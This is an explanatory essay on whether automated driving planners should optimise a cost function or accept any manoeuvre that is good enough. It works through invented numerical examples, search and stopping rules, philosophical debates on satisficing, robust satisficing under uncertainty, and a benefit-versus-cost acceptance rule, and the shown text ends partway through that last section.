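# Satisficing and optimising as design goals for automated driving

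## How driving software chooses, and what "good enough" means there

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. Such systems already carry passengers. Waymo reported in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

An automated driving system must repeatedly choose what to do next, and its designers can set up that choice in two ways. An optimising system takes the option that scores best on a stated measure. A satisficing system takes an option because it meets a standard of acceptability, whether or not a better one exists. Designers face the same choice between optimising and satisficing when they set limits on the software and when they train it, and companies and regulators face it when they decide whether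 a vehicle may use public roads.

### One planning cycle

A car with an ADS comes up behind a slower car on a quiet two-lane road. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of driving software, divides the software's work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Perception software turns the readings into objects, such as a car 40 metres ahead, a lane line or an empty oncoming lane. Prediction software estimates where the slower car will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point on it, and control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle starts again with new readings a fraction of a second later, so the car drives only the first short piece of each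 plan.

For *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and connected them to the perception software of UniAD, a driving model that learned from data. In each cycle, a planner receives the tracked road users with six-second forecasts of their movement, a mask of the drivable area, the car's own motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It returns a three-second plan made of six points, half a second apart. The lattice planner, one of the sixteen, generates smooth curves that end at different sideways positions, times and speeds. It adds candidates for stopping and for following, and of all those that do not collide with anything in the forecast, it returns the best-scoring one.

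The "cheapest" trajectory is the one with the lowest value on a cost function, a formula that combines risk, delay, discomfort and other factors into one number. The ban on collisions is a constraint, a condition a trajectory must meet to be considered, however well it scores on the cost function.

Many learned planners work similarly, but maximise a score instead of minimising a cost. In *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a trained scorer rates each trajectory in a fixed set against the current scene, and the car follows the highest-rated one. The software in Aurora's driverless lorries proposes and ranks candidate behaviours many times a second (Bagnell, *AI Alignment*, 2024). Other learned systems go straight from sensor readings to steering and braking without listing alternatives, so the car's trade-off between speed and caution comes from its training.

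### A cost with three terms

Suppose the planner behind the slow car has three candidates and scores each from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) for risk, delay and discomfort. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The numbers here are invented.

| Trajectory | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Cost with weights 2, 1, 1 | Cost with weights 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
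| Pass with a wide margin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Pass fast and close | 5 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 14 |

With the first set of weights, the car stays where it is. Doubling the weight on delay makes it pull out to pass, although nothing on the road has changed. The switch comes at a delay weight of 1.2, where staying and passing both score 10.2. Above a delay weight of 5, the fast, close pass has the lowest score of the three options.

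A constraint can prevent that last result. If the planner rejects anything with a risk score above 4, it will never choose the close pass, whatever the weights. The 4 is an acceptance threshold, the limit between acceptable and unacceptable performance. A planner that only satisficed would have thresholds and no total cost. If it accepted risk up to 4, delay up to 7 and discomfort up to 4, staying behind and passing wide would both qualify, and the planner could take whichever it examined first. If the delay limit were 5, only the wide pass would qualify. No candidate would meet a limit of 0, so the designer also has to specify what the car does when every candidate fails.

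Real planners often combine satisficing and optimising. The planner in *CoPlanner* (2025) scores the first part of each plan and discards any plan that gets a zero. It then ranks the remaining plans by their average score across several possible futures, each eight seconds long. If every plan gets a zero in the first step, the car brakes hard.

### Where the weights come from

The same planner can drive very differently depending on the weights someone chooses for it. *SPACeR* (2025) lists ten variants of one lattice planner. The baseline puts a weight of 10 on straying from the centre of the lane and allows speeds up to 30 metres per second. The conservative variant raises that weight to 50 and caps the speed at 20.

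Look picked weights by random search, testing them on 120 recorded scenes for how closely the driving matched that of humans and how rarely it led to collisions. It then used the same weights in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that scores driving out of 100. The best textbook planner scored 41.8 there, against 32.0 for UniAD's own learned planner, but the four that choose their speed by searching a grid of distance against time averaged only 29.4. With these weights, those four could minimise their cost function while barely accelerating from their starting speed. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but fourteen of them also drove more slowly and got less far.

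Aurora learns its costs instead. According to Bagnell, it fits them so that human experts' driving is the most probable choice.

A planner from Delft University of Technology hands the job to a language model. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, start from a cost with this shape:

cost = w₁ × distance from the reference path + w₂ × error in speed + w₃ × steering angle + control effort + collision risk

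Control effort covers acceleration and steering rate, each with its own weight. Collision risk also has an adjustable weight, bringing the total to six. The passenger types a request, and the language model, GPT-4o-mini, outputs an integer from 1 to 10 for each weight, a target speed, and a plain-language description of the change. Software divides each integer by the average of the six and multiplies the result by a base value set by an expert. The passenger reads the description, without seeing the numbers, and approves it or asks for something else. The planner then samples many possible control sequences, averages them with the best-scoring ones counting most, and carries out the first step of the result.

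For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model gave acceleration a weight of 7, speed 5 and collision risk 5. For "We are very late, please be quick", it gave them 2, 9 and 5, and doubled the target speed to 20 metres per second. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, so although the weight for collision risk stayed at 5, its influence relative to speed fell by 44 per cent.

The effect on the driving was small. In a simulated merge into traffic, the car finished in 10.0 seconds for the passenger who was running late and 10.2 for the dizzy one, because the surrounding cars largely set the pace. The dizzy passenger's ride was also slightly rougher than the same passenger's ride after reporting a recovery, with average acceleration of 0.25 against 0.22 metres per second squared, even though the penalty on acceleration was higher during the dizziness. Changing a weight changes what the planner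 prefers, but it controls the car's behaviour less closely than one might expect from the numbers.

The Delft formula also contains a threshold that the language model cannot change. Any trajectory with a predicted collision probability above 0.05 takes a very large fixed penalty. Below that level, risk still counts in proportion to its weight. The threshold did not make every set of weights safe. In a harder merge, the researchers gave the model a description of the scene that included the words "No immediate collision risk is present", and the car accelerated aggressively and hit another vehicle. They attributed the crash to the description, which had led the model to give collision risk too little priority before the merge was complete. A cautious description got the car through the merge but left it slow to regain speed afterwards. Switching from the cautious description to the first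 one partway through solved both problems.

### Simon's idea

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956. In his 1978 lecture for the Nobel prize in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, he traced the idea to a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. Two officials agreed on what the playgrounds were for but fought over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure the good it did. Simon developed the point in his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and turned it into a formal model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In the model, a decision maker sets an aspiration level, the value an option must reach to be accepted, then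 searches and stops at the first option that reaches it. Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and has to answer each offer before seeing the next.

Simon had three reasons for thinking that people need such a rule. First, they can compute only so much. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and found that a player looking only for a clearly winning line could manage by examining fewer than 100. Second, they have limited information. The house seller, for example, does not know what tomorrow's buyers will bid. Third, they can't always measure their goals on a common scale. A person comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige generally has no set of weights for adding them up. Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

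All three reasons for satisficing apply to driving. The Delft planner has a tenth of a second per cycle, no planner knows what the driver ahead intends, and there is no agreed way to weigh a minute's delay against a small chance of injury. Simon's moving aspiration level is harder to apply, because it would lead a planner to accept more risk in heavy traffic, where safe gaps are rarer. *CoPlanner* keeps its standard fixed and brakes instead.

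### An acceptable manoeuvre and an acceptable vehicle

"Is it safe enough?" can refer to a single manoeuvre or to the vehicle as a whole, and people often confuse the two. Driving software decides many times a second whether a manoeuvre is acceptable, based on what the car has detected and a forecast of the next few seconds. Whether the vehicle should be allowed on public roads at all is a decision people make over months, using test results and crash records, under whatever release standards the law sets.

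Waymo separates checks on how the car drives from the decision to deploy it. While the car drives, a second safety system, described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), checks every trajectory that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when one fails. To decide whether to deploy, Waymo uses what it calls a readiness framework, which combines several kinds of measurement with expert judgement. The company also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, presents the safety case as a formal way to explain how a company decided that a vehicle could operate without a human driver.

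Even if every manoeuvre passes the planner's safety check, the vehicle may not be safe enough overall. Suppose a planner accepts any manoeuvre with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and the car takes about that much risk once a mile. Each manoeuvre looks very safe, but over 200 million miles the fleet would crash about 200 times. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the crashes are and how human drivers do over the same distance. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planner can also accept a trajectory that would hit that pedestrian. Conversely, a vehicle with an excellent safety record will sometimes make a manoeuvre that nobody would defend.

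The two levels can also follow different rules. A company can optimise every manoeuvre but satisfice at release, by putting the car on the road once it meets the standard and improving it later.

### The case for each

The argument for optimising is that it uses all the information the planner has and gets as much safety as the available options allow. Suppose two trajectories have equal delay and comfort, but one has a 4 per cent chance of collision and the other 0.1 per cent. Both meet a 5 per cent threshold, so a planner that stops at the first acceptable option may take the riskier one. An optimiser takes the safer one, with no added delay or discomfort. The Delft formula gets this benefit by penalising risk even below its threshold. An optimiser can also select a trajectory whenever there is at least one candidate, while a set of thresholds can reject them all.

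Simon considered a version of this objection, that a seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of his replies was that offers may come one at a time, so the seller can't compare them. That reply is weak within a planning cycle, where the candidates are all available at once. It is stronger from one cycle to the next, because gaps in oncoming traffic arrive one at a time, and a car that lets one go cannot know when a better one will come.

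The argument for satisficing begins with the scoring formula, which leaves things out, so the trajectory with the best score may not be the best one to drive. Simon described the choice as one between the optimum for a simplified world and a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and held that neither approach is better in general. Look's near-stationary planners and the Delft crash both involved software optimising a formula that a person or a language model had weighted badly.

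Thresholds are also easier to state and to check. A passenger or regulator can check whether the car stayed on the roadway, but would struggle to judge whether 100 was the right weight for collision risk. Aurora's software learns most of its driving from human examples, but the company still writes fixed rules such as "don't depart the roadway" by hand. Bagnell says many of these rules cover very rare events, like wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where learned behaviour is weakest and expert examples may not exist.

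*Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) describes a driver who has followed a slow car for a long time on a nearly empty road and suddenly notices that passing would be easy. The paper argues that few people would call that driver irrational, and concludes that "being good enough is required, and being optimal is optional". A defender of optimising can accept the example but reply that the driver lost only time, and that passengers might have wanted the overlooked option found if it had been safer. The defender can also object that satisficing requires a numerical threshold, and that choosing 0.05 over 0.01 takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a weight for an optimiser.

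## Is satisficing a rival to optimising or a form of it?

In a planner, "good enough" can have at least three meanings. An option may pass a fixed limit, such as the 0.05 threshold for collision probability in the Delft planner. Its cost may be within a guaranteed factor of the lowest possible cost. Or finding a better option would probably take more effort than the improvement was worth. A planner can apply a fixed limit without knowing anything about the alternatives, but the other two tests depend on how good the alternatives are, which puts them closer to optimising.

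### Within a set factor of the best

Weighted A* search is a common way to get a guaranteed factor. Ordinary A* finds the cheapest route through a network of points. For each point n, it adds the cost of getting there, g(n), to an estimate of the cost still to come, h(n), and it always explores the point with the lowest total next. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete route it accepts is the cheapest. Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than 1:

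f(n) = g(n) + w × h(n)

The extra weight makes the search favour points that seem close to the goal, so it usually examines fewer points but may return a worse route.

Suppose a car has to reach an exit lane beyond a slow lorry. Dropping in behind the lorry costs 4 at first and 6 to finish, a total of 10. Overtaking costs 7 and then 5, a total of 12. After the first step, the planner's estimates of the remaining cost are 6 for dropping in and 2 for overtaking. Ordinary A* explores overtaking first, because 7 + 2 is less than 4 + 6, and finds that its full cost is 12. Dropping in might still cost only 10, so the search explores that plan too and returns it as the lower-cost option. With w at 1.5, dropping in scores 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13, so the search reaches the exit by overtaking at a cost of 12 and stops without working out the rest of the other plan.

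The returned route costs at most w times as much as the optimal route. When the search accepts a route of cost C, some point n on the optimal route is still unexplored, and its total is at least C. Since h never overestimates, that total is at most w times the optimal route's cost. In the example, the guarantee limited the cost to 15, and the search returned a route of cost 12.

A fixed limit on collision risk and a guarantee to stay within a given factor of the lowest available risk can each allow a trajectory that the other rules out. If the safest available trajectory has a 4 per cent chance of collision, a factor of 1.5 allows up to 6 per cent, which exceeds a 5 per cent limit. If the safest has a 0.001 per cent chance, the same factor rules out 0.002 per cent, which is far below the limit. The factor controls how much safety the car gives up by not searching further, but it offers no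 protection when every option is bad.

### When to stop looking

The third meaning has an exact form. Suppose a planner examines candidates one at a time and can always go back to the best one so far, which has a score of r. Each new candidate has a random score X and costs c to examine. If X is higher than r, the planner gains X − r, and otherwise it gains nothing. The average gain from one more look is E[max(X − r, 0)], where E means the average over all the values X might take. Another look is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds c, so the planner should stop once its best score reaches the r that satisfies

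c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

It only has to evaluate the next look. Its best score so far never falls, so if the next look isn't worthwhile, no later one will be either.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new candidate beats r with probability 1 − r, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − r)/2. Multiplying the two gives c = (1 − r)²/2, and therefore

r = 1 − √(2c)

At a cost of 0.02 per candidate, the planner should accept the first one that scores 0.8 or more. Lower and higher thresholds both do worse:

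| Accept the first score of at least | Average score accepted | Average number examined | Average search cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

A car keeps moving while its planner searches. At 20 metres per second, it travels 2 metres every 100 milliseconds. Suppose a slow planner takes 100 milliseconds per candidate plan, and that losing 2 metres of room is equivalent to losing 0.02 on the scoring scale. The planner should then accept the first plan that scores at least 0.8. At 40 metres per second, the loss per candidate doubles and this threshold falls to 0.72. Lowering the threshold at higher speeds is reasonable if the score measures comfort or progress. If it measures safety, the planner will accept riskier plans at the speeds where a crash would do the most harm, unless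 the designer also sets a fixed minimum.

Faster computing raises the threshold. A planner that evaluates 100 candidates in those 100 milliseconds loses only 2 centimetres on each, so c is 0.0002 and the threshold is 0.98. As the time per candidate falls, the best stopping rule gets closer to plain optimising. The loss may be smaller still in a real car, which keeps following its previous plan while it computes the next.

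Whether a planner that stops searching at a score of 0.8 is satisficing or optimising depends on why it stops, according to Schmidtz (1992) in *Rationality within Reason*. A satisficer stops because the option is good enough. A "subtle" optimiser stops because further search isn't worth the effort. They may stop at the same option, but the optimiser needs to estimate the effort of searching and the chance of finding something better, while the satisficer needs only the threshold. A car can combine the two approaches if an engineer calculates the threshold of 0.8 in advance and the planner applies it without repeating the calculation.

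The calculation also relies on knowing how candidates' scores are distributed, which a planner in an unfamiliar scene may not know. Schmidtz points out that finding the ideal moment to stop is itself a search that takes time. A shopper can waste time both looking for the best toothpaste and working out exactly when to give up. Schmidtz concludes that the shopper has to accept a rough answer at some level.

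### Turning down something better

Philosophers mostly agree that it can be sensible to stop a search early when continuing would take more time, effort or money. They disagree about whether it can be rational to choose a worse option when a better one is available and would take no more of these.

Michael Slote argued in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that it can be rational to choose a good option when a better one is available. His example is a house seller who takes a good offer at once, though waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk. The seller isn't anxious or in a hurry, and wants no more than a good price. Schmidtz doubts that intuitions about this case are reliable, because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and people's sense of what is reasonable comes from those markets.

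Schmidtz then considers a case in which the seller doesn't have to wait for a better offer. Offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. Schmidtz argues that the seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too.

Schmidtz gives satisficing a large role in pursuing what he calls local goals, such as finding a house, which compete for time with everything else a person wants. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85 per cent, and he bought it. Settling for less than the best house can help someone's life as a whole go better, so Schmidtz sees satisficing as a tool for a broader kind of optimising.

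Schmidtz also suggests when to satisfice. People have more reason to stop at the first option that fits when they know more precisely what they want, and they can pick the best more easily when they know more about their alternatives. Once a planner has scored all its candidates within a planning cycle, the alternatives are known, and Schmidtz's reasoning favours choosing the best. The engineers who built the planner often have more reason to satisfice, because they know what they want but can't compare every possible design when deciding how many trajectories to generate, how far ahead to look and how long to spend tuning the weights.

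*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper, goes further and treats nearly all sensible satisficing as optimising under another description. One of its examples comes from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and had the chance to go to Rome. She thought she would be happier in Rome but stayed where she was. The paper supposes that Rome is worth 12 units of enjoyment a day and the Riviera 10, that seven days remain, and that the journey takes one of them and its hassle subtracts 2 units. Rome then comes to 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 and the Riviera to 7 × 10 = 70, so by this count Greenspan gave up nothing by staying. More generally, the paper argues that any good reason for choosing the lesser option must point to something of value, and that if this value makes up for the whole difference, the option wasn't lesser.

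The problem with this argument is that someone can make it fit almost any choice by adding an extra unit of hassle after the event. A purely formal version gives every acceptable option a score of 1 and every other option 0, so picking any acceptable option maximises the score. A planner redescribed this way still takes the first trajectory that passes and misses any safer one further down the list.

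The paper concedes that people's reasoning is hard to observe and open to interpretation. With hand-written driving software, however, engineers can read the code to see whether the planner compares acceptable trajectories or stops at the first. They can also give the planner two acceptable trajectories in both orders and see whether its choice changes. The second test also works on a learned planner if it scores a list of candidates.

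The paper's stronger point is that it can be possible to optimise across goals that lack a common scale, which defenders of satisficing often deny. Its example is a highway engineer choosing a road surface for drainage, ease of paving and durability. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, porous asphalt scores 0.59, hot-rolled asphalt 0.66 and concrete 0.70. Nobody can prove that those weights are right, but given how the surfaces rate on each goal, concrete wins whenever durability has more than half the total weight, so rough priorities are enough to settle the choice. They would settle far less in the earlier overtaking example, where raising the weight on delay from 1 to 1.2 changed the car's decision.

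Sometimes there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows the case of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves every day, forever. Whatever day the owner picks, the next would have been better, yet never drinking it is the worst outcome. The sensible course is to choose a late date and stick to it. According to *We Are Optimizers*, stopping anywhere in an endless series like this counts as optimal. This is a very broad use of "optimal", since it would include drinking the wine on the first day. A car waiting for a gap in traffic has an easier problem, because the delay eventually outweighs any improvement in the gap.

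In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker argues that the two sides are partly debating different things. People often turn down the best option on one measure because something else matters to them, such as a promise, a right or a family member. Tucker distinguishes this "motivated submaximization" from satisficing proper, in which someone wants a certain amount of a good and no more, purely for its own sake. He finds that most arguments for satisficing, including Slote's, support only motivated submaximization. By this standard, a planner that rejects the quickest trajectory because it crosses a solid line is respecting a constraint rather than satisficing, and it may optimise everything else.

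### When the safer trajectory costs nothing

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley argued against moral theories that let people do less than the best as long as the result reaches some baseline. As Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), Bradley showed that these theories allow a person to prevent an improvement for no reason, provided the outcome stays above the baseline.

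The same problem arises in a car choosing between the two acceptable trajectories described earlier, which differ only in their collision risks of 4 and 0.1 per cent. Suppose the planner meets this choice 1,000 times and finds the riskier trajectory first in half of them. If it always takes the first acceptable option, it would have about 20 collisions on average, compared with one if it always took the safer trajectory.

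Schmidtz's defence of satisficing in search can be applied to a planner that stops at the first acceptable trajectory. The planner never evaluates the safer trajectory, so it doesn't reject an option already found to be safer. This defence holds when examining the next candidate would take too long, but it rarely would if each candidate takes a hundredth of the cycle. The defence fails if the planner has already scored both trajectories.

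Tucker offers a more ambitious reply, arguing that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. The great pain of an operation requires someone to avoid it, unless there is a stronger reason to have it. The pleasure of a snack makes eating it reasonable, but he thinks it might not make skipping it unreasonable. He suggests that people could likewise be required to take the improvements in well-being they need to be well off, but free to take or leave the rest. Someone with nine million units of well-being could then turn down one more without being irrational. Tucker claims only that this view survives the usual objections, and says there is no good argument yet that it is true.

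Even if Tucker is right, his reply is of little help to a designer. His examples concern people deciding how much of a good they want for themselves, but a planner's extra risk falls on passengers and people outside the car, who haven't agreed to do without the improvement. Being permitted to choose the worse option also gives an engineer no reason to build a planner that does so, when the planner could avoid it by comparing two stored numbers.

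Chappell responds by moving the threshold from the outcome to the effort. A person is required to make only a limited effort, but must do as much good as possible within that limit. For a planner, effort could be computing time. It would generate and score candidate trajectories for 100 milliseconds, then take the best. Once two trajectories have scores, choosing the safer one needs almost no further effort, so the rule requires it. But a time limit takes no account of the stakes. If every trajectory found within 100 milliseconds would hit a pedestrian, the rule returns the least bad one, whereas a planner with a risk threshold would reject them all and do something else, such as brake hard.

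A different repair keeps the outcome threshold and adds a second step: find the trajectories that meet it, then drop any dominated option. An option is dominated if another beats it in some respect and equals or beats it in every other. Suppose the limits are a 5 per cent chance of collision and 5 seconds of delay:

| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 3.0 s | Dropped, because Q is safer and no slower |
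| Q | 0.1% | 3.0 s | Kept |
| R | 3% | 2.9 s | Kept, because it is slightly quicker than Q |
| S | 6% | 1.0 s | Rejected, because it is over the risk limit |

This answers Bradley's objection as stated. The planner will never choose P when Q is available, and it needs no weights to rank Q above P. It can also carry out the two steps in either order, because any trajectory that dominates an acceptable one does at least as well on every limit and so is also acceptable.

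The repair requires the planner to score all its candidates before comparing them, which loses the time that satisficing was supposed to save. It also doesn't rule out R in favour of Q, although R has 30 times the risk and saves only a tenth of a second. Almost any trajectory can survive if it is marginally quicker or smoother than the rest, because the rule rejects a trajectory only when another improves on it without being worse in any respect.

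One fix is to ignore small differences in delay, say those under half a second. Q then beats R. But if there are 20 trajectories, each 0.4 seconds slower and very slightly safer than the last, each one loses to the next because their delays count as equal. Only the slowest survives, although it is 7.6 seconds slower than the quickest and perhaps only trivially safer. To avoid this, the designer has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is what a cost function's weights express. A threshold with a dominance check therefore still needs a way to make the final choice. Goodrich and colleagues propose one that compares each manoeuvre's benefit with its cost.

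### Choosing a plan that can survive a mistake

All these rules assume the planner's estimates are correct, whereas robust satisficing allows for the possibility that they are wrong. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) describes it as asking what outcome would be good enough and which option would still deliver that outcome under the widest range of conditions.

They give the example of a student choosing between two American universities, Brown and Swarthmore, mainly to study field biology. Suppose Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one. If one leaves Brown, the student can still get a satisfactory education there, but if the only one at Swarthmore leaves, the student's plan is ruined. The student can see that Brown is the more robust choice without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

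The mathematics comes from info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed. It begins with a best estimate, written û, and surrounds it with a set of possible true values, U(α, û), which grows as the error α grows. The robustness of a plan d is

max { α ≥ 0 : d meets the standard for every u in U(α, û) }

This is the largest error the plan can tolerate. The decision maker chooses the plan for which it is highest.

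Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to stop, and its software estimates the friction between tyres and road at 0.7. The higher the friction, the harder the car can brake before it skids. Plan A brakes late and hard and needs friction of at least 0.5. Plan B starts earlier, brakes gently and needs only 0.3. The standard is to stop without skidding. If α is the error as a share of the estimate, the lowest friction in the set is 0.7 × (1 − α), so the plans can tolerate errors of

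A: (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 = 29 per cent

B: (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 57 per cent

Robust satisficing chooses B. If the estimate is right, both plans work, and a planner that relied on it might choose A because the car keeps its speed for longer. If the road is wet and the true friction is 0.4, only A skids. If the road is icy and the friction is 0.1, both skid.

B is more robust than A but needs more distance to stop. At 20 metres per second, A needs about 41 metres and B about 68. With an obstacle 60 metres ahead, B would fail even with a perfect friction estimate, so only A would be acceptable. In general, demanding more of a plan reduces the error it can tolerate.

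Schwartz and colleagues present robust satisficing as a standard for good decisions, not just a shortcut for people with limited time. Their argument rests on the decision maker lacking information that extra processing can't supply. A faster chip won't help a planner work out how slippery the road is around the next bend. Schwartz and colleagues accept that robust satisficing still maximises confidence in a good enough outcome.

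The rule needs a standard, a best estimate and a way to measure errors, but not probabilities. If only friction is uncertain, B wins on any reasonable measure. With two uncertain quantities, which plan wins can depend on the measure. Suppose plan C can tolerate a 40 per cent error in friction but only 10 per cent in the speed of an oncoming car, and plan D can tolerate 20 per cent in each. If the designer treats equal percentages as equal errors, C can tolerate errors of up to 10 per cent and D up to 20, so D wins. If the designer trusts the speed reading more, and counts a 2.5 per cent error in speed or a 10 per cent error in friction as one unit, C can tolerate four units of error and D only two, so C wins.

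### The worst-case objection

Sniedovich (2011), in *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis*, argues that info-gap's measure of robustness is "a Maximin model in disguise". Maximin is a rule that the mathematician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. It judges each option by its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich's website sets the two formulas side by side in *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*

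The friction example shows how robust satisficing can be restated as a maximin problem. Suppose the planner chooses a plan and an error α, and an opponent picks the worst friction within that error. The planner scores α if the car stops without skidding, and 0 if it skids. With plan B and an error of 57 per cent, the opponent can only lower the friction to just over 0.3, so the planner scores 0.57. If the planner tries 60 per cent, the opponent picks 0.28, the car skids and the score is 0. The highest score the planner can guarantee is B's robustness, so the maximin rule and robust satisficing give the same answer.

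Schwartz and colleagues call the worst-case approach a cousin of robust satisficing but distinguish the two because people sometimes can't say what the worst outcome would be, and because robust satisficing aims at a good enough result across many conditions rather than at protection from disaster. Those reasons don't answer the mathematical point, but they describe a practical difference. An ordinary worst-case planner starts with a fixed range of conditions. If that range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, both plans skid in the worst case, and the planner must compare how badly they skid. If it runs from 0.55 to 0.85, neither skids, and the planner can take the quicker one. Robust satisficing chooses the plan that tolerates the wider range of conditions before failing, which is B in both cases.

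*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* makes a more damaging criticism, that the method has a built-in local focus. It works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure. Suppose the estimate is that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, but the pedestrian might step up to 4 metres into the road. Plan E fails if the pedestrian steps between 1 and 1.5 metres into the road, and works otherwise. Plan F fails at any distance over 1.2 metres. The method ranks F above E because F tolerates 1.2 metres of error and E only 1, although E works over far more of the range. This doesn't affect the braking example, where B works on every road where A does. It matters when the estimate could be badly wrong, which is when a planner most needs a robust method.

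A natural fix is to count all the conditions in which each plan works, however far they are from the estimate. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) study such a method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed for long-term planning. Analysts applied it to climate policy by comparing taxes and subsidies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They judged each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best available result in the same scenario. A low-regret policy is good enough relative to the optimum, so the standard again depends on the best option.

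Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting the conditions in which a plan works relies on probabilities after all. To say that a plan works in "more" cases, someone has to decide how much each case counts, and treating equal ranges equally looks a lot like calling them equally likely. If every friction value from 0 to 0.7 were equally likely, braking plan A would have a 29 per cent chance of working and plan B a 57 per cent chance, the same figures as their robustness. The probabilities don't affect the choice between A and B, because B has at least as good a chance whatever they are. They do matter when choosing between E and F, because E fails over a small part of the range, and F is safer if pedestrians who step out usually stop between 1 and 1.2 metres from the kerb.

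Mogensen and Thorstad think robust satisficing maximises only in a "shallow sense". They compare it to tallying, in which a person counts the points in favour of each option and picks the one with the most. Tallying maximises a count, but people generally regard it as a simple rule of thumb.

What the rule maximises still affects how the car drives. A planner could instead choose the plan that is best, rather than satisfactory, over the widest range of conditions. Suppose friction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and A is better than B whenever it works because it is quicker. A is then best from 0.5 to 0.9 and B only from 0.3 to 0.5, so this planner would choose A. A planner looking for the widest satisfactory range would choose B, which is satisfactory from 0.3 to 0.9. At a friction of 0.4, a car following A would skid and one following B would stop.

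## Accepting or rejecting a manoeuvre on its own merits

A planner with separate limits on risk and delay cannot accept slightly more risk in return for much faster progress. Michael Goodrich, Wynn Stirling and Erwin Boer, of Brigham Young University and a Nissan research laboratory in Massachusetts, developed a rule that allows this trade-off. It scores each manoeuvre once for its benefits and once for its drawbacks, and accepts the manoeuvre if the benefits are large enough relative to the drawbacks. A planner can apply the rule to one manoeuvre without knowing which others are available.

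### The rule and its sets

Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, call the benefit score "accuracy", meaning how well an action serves the controller's main goal. They call the cost score "liability", which covers the resources an action uses and the hazards it creates. An action is acceptable if

benefit ≥ b × cost

The number b, called "rejectivity", is the minimum benefit per unit of cost that an action must provide for the planner to accept it. The planner rejects more actions when b is higher. Each action has its own threshold, b times its cost, whereas Simon's model applies the same aspiration level to every option.

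Goodrich and colleagues derive the rule by asking when accepting an action is worth at least as much as rejecting it. Accepting it earns the benefit, which has a weight of α, and rejecting it saves the cost, which has a weight of 1 − α. The planner should therefore accept when

α × benefit ≥ (1 − α) × cost

Dividing both sides by α gives the rule, with b = (1 − α)/α. When b is 1, benefit and cost count equally, and when b is 0.5, benefit counts twice as much as cost. The rule is an optimal test for accepting or rejecting each action, but it doesn't identify the best one. As with a cost function, someone has to choose the weights, here by setting b.

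Suppose a car is behind a slower one on a nearly empty road, and its planner has five options with these invented scores:

| Manoeuvre | Benefit | Cost | Acceptable at b = 0.5? | Acceptable at b = 1? | Undominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drop back | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass with a wide margin | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass fast and close | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes | No | Yes |
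| Stop on the shoulder | 0 | 0.05 | No | No | Yes |

The close pass has a cost of 0.90 and a benefit of 0.80. At b = 0.5 it needs a benefit of at least 0.45, so the planner accepts it. At b = 1 it needs at least 0.90, so the planner rejects it.

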